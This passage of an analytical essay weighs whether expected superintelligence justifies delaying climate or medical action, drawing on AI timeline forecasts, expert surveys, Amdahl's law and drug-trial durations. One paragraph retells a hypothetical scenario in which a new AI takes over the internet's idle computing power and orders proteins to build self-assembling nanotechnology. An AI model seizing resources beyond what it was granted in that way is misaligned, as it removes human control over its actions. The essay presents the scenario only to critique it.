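Some people in the technology industry now hold a view close to the one Schroeder attacked in 2008. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a conference in Washington in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it is not organised to meet them, and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Altman was less definite about the timing in his essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he expected "fixing the climate" to happen incrementally and such triumphs to "eventually become commonplace". In June 2024 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that data centres would add at most 6 per cent to energy demand and that AI would "certainly" bring a larger reduction than that.

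Gates's claim does not depend on a superintelligence, and others have tried to quantify it. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that if industries widely adopted existing AI applications, the savings in 2035 would equal about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, or between 1 and 2 billion tonnes of CO2. The agency added that nothing at present ensures such adoption. Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, were more hopeful. They estimated that AI could cut emissions in electricity, food and road vehicles by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035.

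UNEP estimates that in 2035, even if countries carry out all their pledges, including those that depend on foreign help, emissions will be 6 billion tonnes above the below-2°C scenario and 16 billion tonnes above the lowest overshoot scenario. A reduction as large as Stern's highest estimate would close most of the first gap and about a third of the second. If it happened, it would be one of the most useful climate measures available, and it would come from ordinary software for running power grids and designing materials. This supports Cascio's reply to Schroeder that help can come long before superintelligence.

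AI also adds to emissions. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or around 1.6 per cent of the world's supply. At the world's average emissions per unit of electricity, this produces roughly 0.2 billion tonnes of CO2, less than half a per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions. Only part of this is due to AI, since data centres also run email, video and banking. The growth is more worrying than the total, as the International Energy Agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, nearly twice as much as in 2025.

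On these numbers the possible savings are several times larger than the emissions, as Gates said. But the emissions are already happening, while the savings are estimates that depend on enough firms and power companies changing how they work. Neither figure includes other ways AI can raise emissions, such as helping oil companies find more oil or making things cheaper so that people buy more of them. In the United States, emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than in any other country, which NDTV attributes to higher electricity demand and a return to coal. Data centres are one of several sources of that demand.

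Schmidt's argument is also flawed because missing climate goals does not make later emissions matter less. UNEP has since confirmed his prediction that the world will miss its goals, in the case of limiting warming to 1.5°C without overshoot. But it also warns that every fraction of a degree and every year above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible change, so a world that has missed one target has at least as much reason to avoid missing the next. There are also options besides betting on AI or constraining it, since a company can build a data centre and pay for enough new clean power to run it.

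### What waiting costs even if rescue comes

A commenter on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quoted Tim Tyler's prediction that people will have AI and nanotechnology within 50 years and that climate change will then be "an irrelevant storm in a teacup". UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at the current level put around 200 billion tonnes of CO2 into the air and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. If the technology took 50 years to arrive, emissions at that rate would add 2 trillion tonnes and roughly another degree, taking warming from 1.4°C to about 2.4°C before the technology could be used. By then the corals would be dead, and several generations would have lived through the heat.

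Even a short wait adds carbon dioxide that would have to be removed later, which is usually harder than not burning the coal. Removing the 200 billion tonnes from a five-year delay would take at least 90 exajoules, and about 1,800 exajoules, or three years of world energy use, with plants like Keith's. Waiting from 2025 until Schroeder's date of 2033 would add about 320 billion tonnes, as much as UNEP's scenario already requires people to remove this century.

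This changes the condition for waiting, p > 1 − C/L, which treated a rescue as free. Let R be the loss that remains if the rescue comes. It includes the cost of the repair, the harm people suffer in the meantime, and whatever nobody can restore. Someone who waits can now expect to lose pR + (1 − p)L, so waiting is the cheaper choice only if

p > (L − C) ÷ (L − R)

If the unrepaired damage L is ten times the cost C of acting, and R is half of C, waiting is justified only if the chance of a rescue is above about 95 per cent, compared with 90 per cent before. If R is as large as C, even a certain rescue does not justify waiting. This is the main reason why believing that superintelligence is near does not justify climate inaction. Someone can be certain that it is near and still find that acting now costs less.

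A believer could answer that a superintelligence would make the repair so cheap that R comes close to zero. The energy part of the repair might become cheap, but that would not reduce the harm suffered during the wait. Nobody has a well-founded value for p either. *Global warming and artificial intelligence*, a scholarly chapter that criticises "tech utopians like Ray Kurzweil" for neglecting present troubles, points out that besides the rare events people know about but cannot predict, there are others that nobody has imagined. A required probability of 95 per cent would be hard to justify in a forecast about such a machine.

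Governments are already relying on future technology to repair the climate, though on a smaller scale. UNEP's pathway back to 1.5°C depends on removing 320 billion tonnes of CO2 with an industry that now removes about 2 million tonnes a year. Climate Analytics (2026), a research institute, criticised an earlier UNEP report on overshoot, published in September, for sidelining analyses in which governments cut emissions as hard as they can, halt warming by mid-century and bring it well below 1.5°C by 2100. It repeated the complaint that the report was "a call to apathy". That seems harsh, since UNEP asks for faster cuts starting immediately, but a promise to remove CO2 later does make it easier to emit now, whether the promise relies on a superintelligence or on direct air capture plants that haven't been built yet.

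## When superintelligence is expected to arrive

Whether superintelligence comes too late for the remaining climate targets depends on when it arrives, which people have been trying to predict for sixty years. In 1965, Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. By 1993, when Vinge predicted superintelligence "within thirty years", such forecasts had a poor reputation. Vinge mentions the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To be more specific, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

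Vinge based his forecast on hardware, but nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. He reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, and that the gap could therefore be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap would take ten doublings, or fifteen years, to close, and the larger one 33 doublings, or about fifty years. Counting from 1992, that gives 2007 for the smaller gap and 2042 for the larger.

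Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, have hardly changed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* he again said that by 2029 computers would match people in the areas where people are still superior, and then quickly exceed them. His shorter-range record is mixed. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of his 1999 predictions about life in 2019, and they rated more than half of the predictions strongly wrong. His predictions for 2009 were considerably more accurate. Many of the failures concerned everyday life, such as a life expectancy of over one hundred, so they are better evidence of how slowly medicine and products change than of how computing progresses.

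Kurzweil's prediction about conversation was more accurate. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The version of the test that Kurzweil agreed to for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor is much harder and uses two-hour interviews.

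### Forecasters and their own lifetimes

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several colleagues hoped to upload their minds to computers and expected the technology to arrive just before they were likely to die. For a talk in 1993, she plotted their predicted dates against their seventieth birthdays. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

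Kevin Kelly re-examined such predictions in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), naming the effect after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. The point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive, and Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about technology are set to come true by that date. His evidence is thin, because only half of the forecasters he found would live to see the singularity they predicted, even if they all reached 100.

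Vinge fits the pattern. He was born in 1944, forecast the singularity by 2023 and died in 2024. Kurzweil would be 97 at his forecast date of 2045, and according to *The Singularity Is Far* he takes hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of living that long. But two cases chosen because they are striking are weak evidence of a general pattern.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 of them. Only 12 of those 55 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on the same data. If people expected AI near the end of their own lives, a seventy-year-old would predict it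 in about ten years and a thirty-year-old in about fifty, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was almost zero (−0.017).

AI Impacts adds that human-level AI does not by itself save anyone from dying, so the law could still hold for predictions of uploading or the singularity. Fear of death may therefore have influenced the people Maes studied, but it poorly explains when AI researchers in general expect AI.

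Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove wrong during the forecaster's career.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The column they took for expertise recorded how each person had reached the prediction, so Kurzweil and Good appeared in both groups. In Armstrong's recount, 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists.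 Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead.

The general-AI researchers' optimism is hard to interpret. They may know more, but people who already believe general AI is close are also more likely to make it their career. Schroeder's date of 2033 was 25 years away when he wrote in 2008.

### The sceptics of 2008

In *Singular Simplicity*, published in the same month as Schroeder's essay, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked the method of extending trends and doubted that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of information technology. He thought the steep rise in productivity since 1750 reflected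 the spread of capitalism more than faster invention.

Nordmann's comparison depends on which inventions one counts, and he underrates some from his own era. He wrote that deaths from stroke continued practically unabated, although the age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States had fallen by more than half since the 1960s. A reader called TomC made a more important objection in a comment on the article, arguing that past acceleration would be evidence for the singularity but that the singularity does not require it. If someone builds a machine that can improve itself, the pace of invention over the previous fifty years makes no difference.

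Nordmann's second argument is stronger. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for so long partly because manufacturers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Nobody had such a plan for medicine or brain science, so people who applied the same curve to those fields were extrapolating from what was already an extrapolation.

Nordmann gave the example of devices that connect a brain to a computer, through which people could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the connection would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending those few bits took great concentration, and that doing much better required far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. The connection was not that fast by 2020, but in 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford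 reported an implant that let a woman who had lost intelligible speech produce 62 words a minute, about 40 per cent of normal conversational speed. They had trained a neural network on her brain signals while she tried to speak, and did not need the knowledge of thought that Nordmann had considered necessary.

Aaronson thought the singularity was far off, mainly because of his experience in theoretical computer science, where people can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it. He had learned to ask which easier questions researchers must answer first, and for human-level AI there seemed to be very many. He also expected that people would discover unforeseen reasons before then why uploading a brain was the wrong goal. He found some support in the Doomsday Argument, which holds that we are unlikely to be among the very first members of a species with an enormous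 future. Michael Vassar, a reader, replied that this argument is equally a reason to expect technology that could end humanity.

Aaronson thought, if forced to guess, that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two flew in 1903.

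Later events have supported Yudkowsky's reply more than Aaronson's guess. At twelve, Aaronson tried to write a program that could hold a conversation, but got stuck on the part that had to understand the user's question. Language models now do this routinely, and in 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. But Yudkowsky's argument also implies that people who do not know how to build something cannot be sure it is near. Aaronson's doubts about nanobots and uploaded brains also still stand, because no system in 2026 comes close to producing them.

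Vinge described how the singularity might fail to happen more precisely than his critics did. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the singularity the most likely future barring catastrophe, but he also imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the software, and elderly enthusiasts in 2040 are still asking where the singularity is. In this scenario, large automation projects fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can use them properly, so manufacturers slow down even though physics would let them continue.

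So far, progress has not stalled in the way Vinge described. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents for programming have quickly become much more useful and popular, and that companies are still rapidly building data centres. Progress could still stall later, but it would have to do so in a different way.

### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

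Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave the best-known argument against Kurzweil's date in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011). They argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they call the "complexity brake". They also argue that discoveries about the brain come irregularly, with long stretches of slow laboratory work between them, so nobody can predict the date by extending a smooth curve.

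AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail, but that is unlikely by 2045 because of the "complexity brake", the growing difficulty of understanding natural systems in more depth. They could copy a brain, but they would need to know how its parts behave as well as how it is structured. Or they could build something equivalent from scratch, but in 2011 AI research seemed far from that and was not improving exponentially.

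Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. He argued that software does improve quickly, citing a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome that specifies it compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeated patterns.

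Neither reply settles the matter. The benchmark concerned one well-defined kind of problem, and solving it faster is different from solving problems that no program could solve before. The genome limits how much design information there is, but a short description, like a compact computer program written by someone else, can still take a very long time to understand.

The systems of 2025 and 2026 came by Allen's third route. Their developers trained large neural networks on text and computer code, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Allen and Greaves's claim that nobody could create the necessary software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition now looks doubtful, and it would be false if systems of this kind surpassed people at everything. The brake may still be real in neuroscience, but AI developers have largely avoided it. This also counts against part of Kurzweil's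 case, because he had expected reverse engineering of the brain to supply much of the software.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Most of these forecasts were too vague to check before the predicted date. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to avoid this in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario full of specific predictions. In it, AI takes over all programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

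In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the scenario with what had happened. Measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that pace, the predicted year-long take-off would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any speed-up from AI doing research, they expected the take-off to come later than that, because computing power and research staff would grow more slowly. In July 2026 they added that the pace was probably nearer 75 per cent of the predicted speed.

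The group's dates have moved much more than these grades suggest. In December 2025 it published a new model. Its central dates were May 2031 for automated programming and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The article attributes the delay to physical limits in the new model, such as electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo told followers that his own prediction was "around 2030", and that even when the group published *AI 2027* its members had expected things to take longer than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

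By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His method started from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo estimated how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must be for an Automated Coder.

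A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the date is to the assumptions. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires eleven doublings of task length. That takes five years at Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of 5.5 months per doubling, and three years and eight months at his new estimate of four months. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change, which rests more on judgement than measurement, saves another 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

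In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how quickly that gain doubles.

In their latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August Kokotajlo, the most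 bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027, and against plans that need more time than that.

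The group's central dates moved by several years within twelve months, so it cannot know the date to within a few months. But its members published their reasons for changing their minds, and their forecast is no longer too distant to check. If nothing like a Superhuman AI Researcher exists at the end of 2027, and nobody has slowed development, the forecast will clearly have failed.

### What each forecast counts as arrival

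Other forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are predicting a different event. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two questions on general AI. A "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous sentences and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a tougher two-hour Turing test, answer expert exam questions, write programs and control a robot that assembles a model car. The dates in the table come from the site's list of AI questions in July 2026.

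The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AI had met a demanding standard, outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The largest survey dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues published the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another was when machines could do the same for every occupation.

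| Forecast | What has to exist | Middle date | Chance by end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | well over 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | over 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | general AI, including the robot | October 2032 | slightly over 50% |
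| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | under 40% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | about 22% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 | under 10% |

The last two rows show how much the forecasts depend on wording. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. Researchers may picture writing and calculation when asked about "tasks", and nurses and plumbers when asked about "occupations". As a group, the experts do not have a precise date in mind if their answers depend this much on one word.

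Definitions also explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since an AI system could run a company's research and still be unable to assemble a model car. But forecasters do disagree about how quickly other advances would follow automated AI research. In *AI 2027*, automated researchers produce superintelligence within months, which would bring the dates in every other row of the table forward to about the same time. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 but not every office job until 2050 must believe that something will delay progress for more than twenty years.

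The middle date was 24 years ahead for both the institute's experts in 2026 and the AI Impacts respondents in 2023, which is within the range Armstrong and Sotala found to be so popular, though this may be a coincidence.

### The chance that 2033 is right

Schroeder's own deadline passed in 2018, so no forecast can rescue anyone who was counting on that one. His date for superintelligence is still useful for a later deadline. Suppose that people need a superintelligence's help by the end of 2033, and let F(y) be the chance that human-level AI exists by the end of year y. With the inequality H + T + E < D, the chance that help comes in time is

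F(D − T − E)

where T is again the length of the take-off and E the time the work takes. In the most favourable case, T and E are zero and the answer is simply F(2033).

The table's last column gives this figure where the sources allow an estimate. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of machines that do every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. On a straight line between these points, the chance rises by 2 percentage points a year to 22 per cent in 2033, which leaves a 78 per cent chance that help comes too late. The institute's experts put the chance of general AI before 2100 at 80 per cent, with half of that before 2050, so the chance is 40 per cent by 2050 and lower by 2033. The Metaculus date for general AI implies roughly a 50 per cent chance that help comes too late.

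If the take-off instead lasts two years and the work takes three, human-level AI must exist by the end of 2028. The AI Impacts figure then drops to 12 per cent, and the Metaculus figure for general AI falls below half, since its median date is almost four years later. "Weakly general" AI would probably arrive just in time, but a machine that can pass a school exam and play a video game is not the kind of AI expected to come to the rescue. Lifland and colleagues' forecast still leaves a year to spare. If they are right and five years are enough, the too-late objection probably fails for a deadline in 2033.

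Two years may be far too short for the take-off. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2022, the median researcher gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and 60 per cent within thirty years. Combining both surveys, again with straight lines between the known points, gives roughly a 3 per cent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2033. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 has a central date of July 2034, which implies a chance only slightly below half, and the group has since come to expect faster progress. Definitions cannot explain the difference, because the two estimates concern nearly the same thing. If the researchers' answers are accurate, the too-late objection is almost certainly right for a 2033 deadline. If the 2025 model is accurate, the objection is about as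 likely to be right as wrong.

Even the shortest forecast does little to justify waiting for superintelligence to solve a problem. If the loss would be ten times the cost of acting now, waiting makes sense only if the chance that superintelligence will prevent the loss for free is above 90 per cent. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that superintelligence will arrive in time and 90 per cent sure that, if it does, it will work on the problem and succeed. The chance that it will prevent the loss is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent, so acting now is still better.

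## Curing disease when experiments take years

Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030. A patient whose cancer will kill her in 2033 still needs someone to find a treatment, show that it works and make enough of it within three years. Whether she survives depends on E, the time an effect takes once superintelligence exists. In medicine, much of E is waiting for cells, animals and people to respond.

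### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made the best-known version of the calendar-time objection a few months after Schroeder's essay. In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he accepted that people could build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps by 2045. He then imagined it appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

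Kelly was attacking a scenario that some believers in the singularity had proposed. In it, the new AI takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours. A few hours later it works out how artificial proteins fold, so it can design molecules with the shapes it needs. It emails rush orders to a dozen protein laboratories, and the proteins arrive in two days. Once someone mixes them, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and builds more advanced nanotechnology. Cures for cancer, heart disease and ageing soon follow.

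Kelly argued against such "thinkism". He said nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading all the existing papers, because they do not contain enough of the right data. The data has to come from experiments, which take days, months or years on living things. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation of a cell can run very fast, but someone has to check it against real cells, which grow at their usual rate.

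Part of the scenario has come true without a superintelligence. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and AI can now design new proteins too. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the company's AI system Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 chosen targets. A specialist used to need weeks or months per target. But only 22 to 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, and it still takes weeks of laboratory tests to find out which ones. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, although nobody outside Anthropic has peer-reviewed the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

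The device in the scenario is much harder to design because all its parts have to work together. Suppose it has ten parts and each design works 35 per cent of the time. If the AI orders one design per part, the chance that all ten work is about 1 in 36,000. If it orders ten designs per part, it has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one working design for every part, but somebody has to test a hundred proteins to find them. A superintelligence would presumably design better proteins than Claude does, but to skip the tests and still have a 90 per cent chance of success, it would need designs that work about 99 per cent of the time.

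Kelly's conclusion that his readers need not worry about the singularity in their lifetimes does not follow. He hoped AI would speed up discovery significantly. If such an AI arrived in 2045 and took twenty years to cure the main diseases of old age, someone who was twenty in 2008 would be 77 by then.

### The limit on the speed-up

Kelly gave no numbers, but a formula from computing makes his point more exact. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run at the same time. The same reasoning applies to research. Take a project's original duration as 1, let f be the share of it that faster thinking can shorten, and let S be the factor by which thinking speeds up. That share now takes f/S and the rest still takes 1 − f, so

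speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

However large S becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − f).

A ten-year drug programme might include seven years of trials. If thinking takes up the other three years, then f, the fraction of the time spent thinking, is 0.3. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as people would finish the programme in 7.3 years. One that thinks instantly would finish in seven, which is 1.43 times as fast as the original programme. Going from ten times human speed to infinite speed therefore saves less than four months.

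In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy applies this law to whole fields of science. He guesses that AI could take over 90 per cent of the work that holds back pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold speed-up. He guesses 30 per cent for commercial aviation, because companies still have to build prototypes, test them and replace whole fleets. That share allows a 1.4-fold speed-up. He warns that such shares can change, since AI may create tools that remove other bottlenecks.

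Greatly speeding up one step of drug development can do little to shorten the whole programme. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports Anthropic's claim that Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut its work on clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That is about 10,000 times faster, but ten weeks is only about 2 per cent of a ten-year programme.

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of the work as fixed, and defenders of a fast take-off mostly dispute exactly that. Their replies are easier to compare if we write

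E = t + n × d

Here t is thinking time, n is the number of experimental rounds that must be done one after another, and d is the average length of a round. In the example, t is three years, and the rest of the time is three rounds of trials lasting two years and four months each. Faster thinking reduces only t, but better thinking might also reduce n or d.

### How long drug trials take

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests whether it is safe, Phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group of patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, reports in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that the phases took an average of 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and regulatory review another 1.3 years, for a total of 10.5 years.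 Buntz gives 10 to 15 years for drug development as a whole. In a fifteen-year programme, trials and review of average length would leave 4.5 years, or 30 per cent, for everything else, the same share as in the example.

Only 7.9 per cent of the drugs that entered Phase 1 reached the market, and Phase 2 had the lowest pass rate, at 29 per cent. These failures weaken the calendar-time objection, because the limit of 1.43 describes a single programme that succeeds. An AI could save far more time by choosing the right drug than by thinking quickly. If three drugs for a disease fail one after another before a fourth works, and each programme takes ten years, the cure takes forty years. An AI that picks the fourth drug first and thinks instantly needs only seven, a speed-up of 5.7. The real gain would be smaller, since many drugs fail early and companies often test several at once.

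It is not yet clear whether AI chooses better drugs. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1, and 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. The usual Phase 2 pass rate is 29%, but if ten drugs each had a 29% chance of passing, four or more would pass about a third of the time.

One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a molecule worth developing. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, on average, while patients on the placebo lost 20. When the results appeared in 2025, six years after the project began, the drug still needed larger trials.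 The Phase 2 trial lasted about a year and a half, although patients took the drug for only twelve weeks. Much of that time went on recruiting patients and organising the study, and an AI might shorten these steps without changing how quickly patients respond to the drug.

A quick trial result is not always enough to judge a drug. The company Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and picked out REC-994 as a possible treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. A year-long trial gave encouraging signs, but they did not hold up in longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by the end of 2025.

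### The fastest vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how far people can shorten a trial when they really want to. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the company Moderna had its vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the release of the genome. Designing it took two of those days, so even a mind that needed no time at all would have speeded up the project by just 0.6 per cent. (The design was quick because researchers had spent years studying related viruses.)

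The other 340 days were still short compared with the previous record of about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Companies overlapped the trial phases and built up production before they knew the results. A vaccine trial can report once enough participants have fallen ill, so a larger trial in a bad epidemic ends sooner. Moderna's trial enrolled 30,000 volunteers and reached 196 cases in about four months. All of this reduced d without any improvement in intelligence.

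But some of the waiting would have taken just as long with more volunteers. Participants received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second dose. Regulators also wanted at least two months of follow-up after that dose for half of the participants.

### Fewer and better experiments

Michael Anissimov answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He proposed speeding up experimentation by running each experiment faster, making it more efficient, running many at once and choosing the most useful ones. He described a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds simultaneously, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagined warehouses full of such machines. He also suggested that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand.

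Running experiments at the same time reduces n only if none of them has to wait for another's result. An AI could avoid the wait by running the follow-up experiments for every possible result in advance. With ten rounds of experiments and four possible results in each, it would have to cover about a million sequences of results. That may be feasible with droplets in Anissimov's warehouses, but not with patients.

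The history of the drug industry suggests that more tests are not enough. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, companies learned to make and test far more molecules. One explanation they gave for the decline is that the industry relied too much on brute-force screening. A molecule that blocks a protein in a dish may do nothing useful in a patient. This strengthens the case for Anissimov's fourth method, choosing better experiments, over his third.

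Anissimov's argument that a better mind needs less data rests partly on a 6 by 7 pixel picture of Napoleon, containing about 168 bits of information, which half the people in a study recognised. But those people already knew Napoleon's face, so they only needed enough information to pick it out from the faces they remembered. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how ageing works. Anissimov is more convincing when he says that doctors could perhaps repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up without fully understanding its causes.

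He also cites the Second World War, when he thinks innovation was three to four times as fast as before, and gives radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear technology and computers as examples. These somewhat overstate the war's effect, since British engineers had demonstrated radar in 1935 and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before the war began. Engineers could also test these inventions without waiting for patients to recover.

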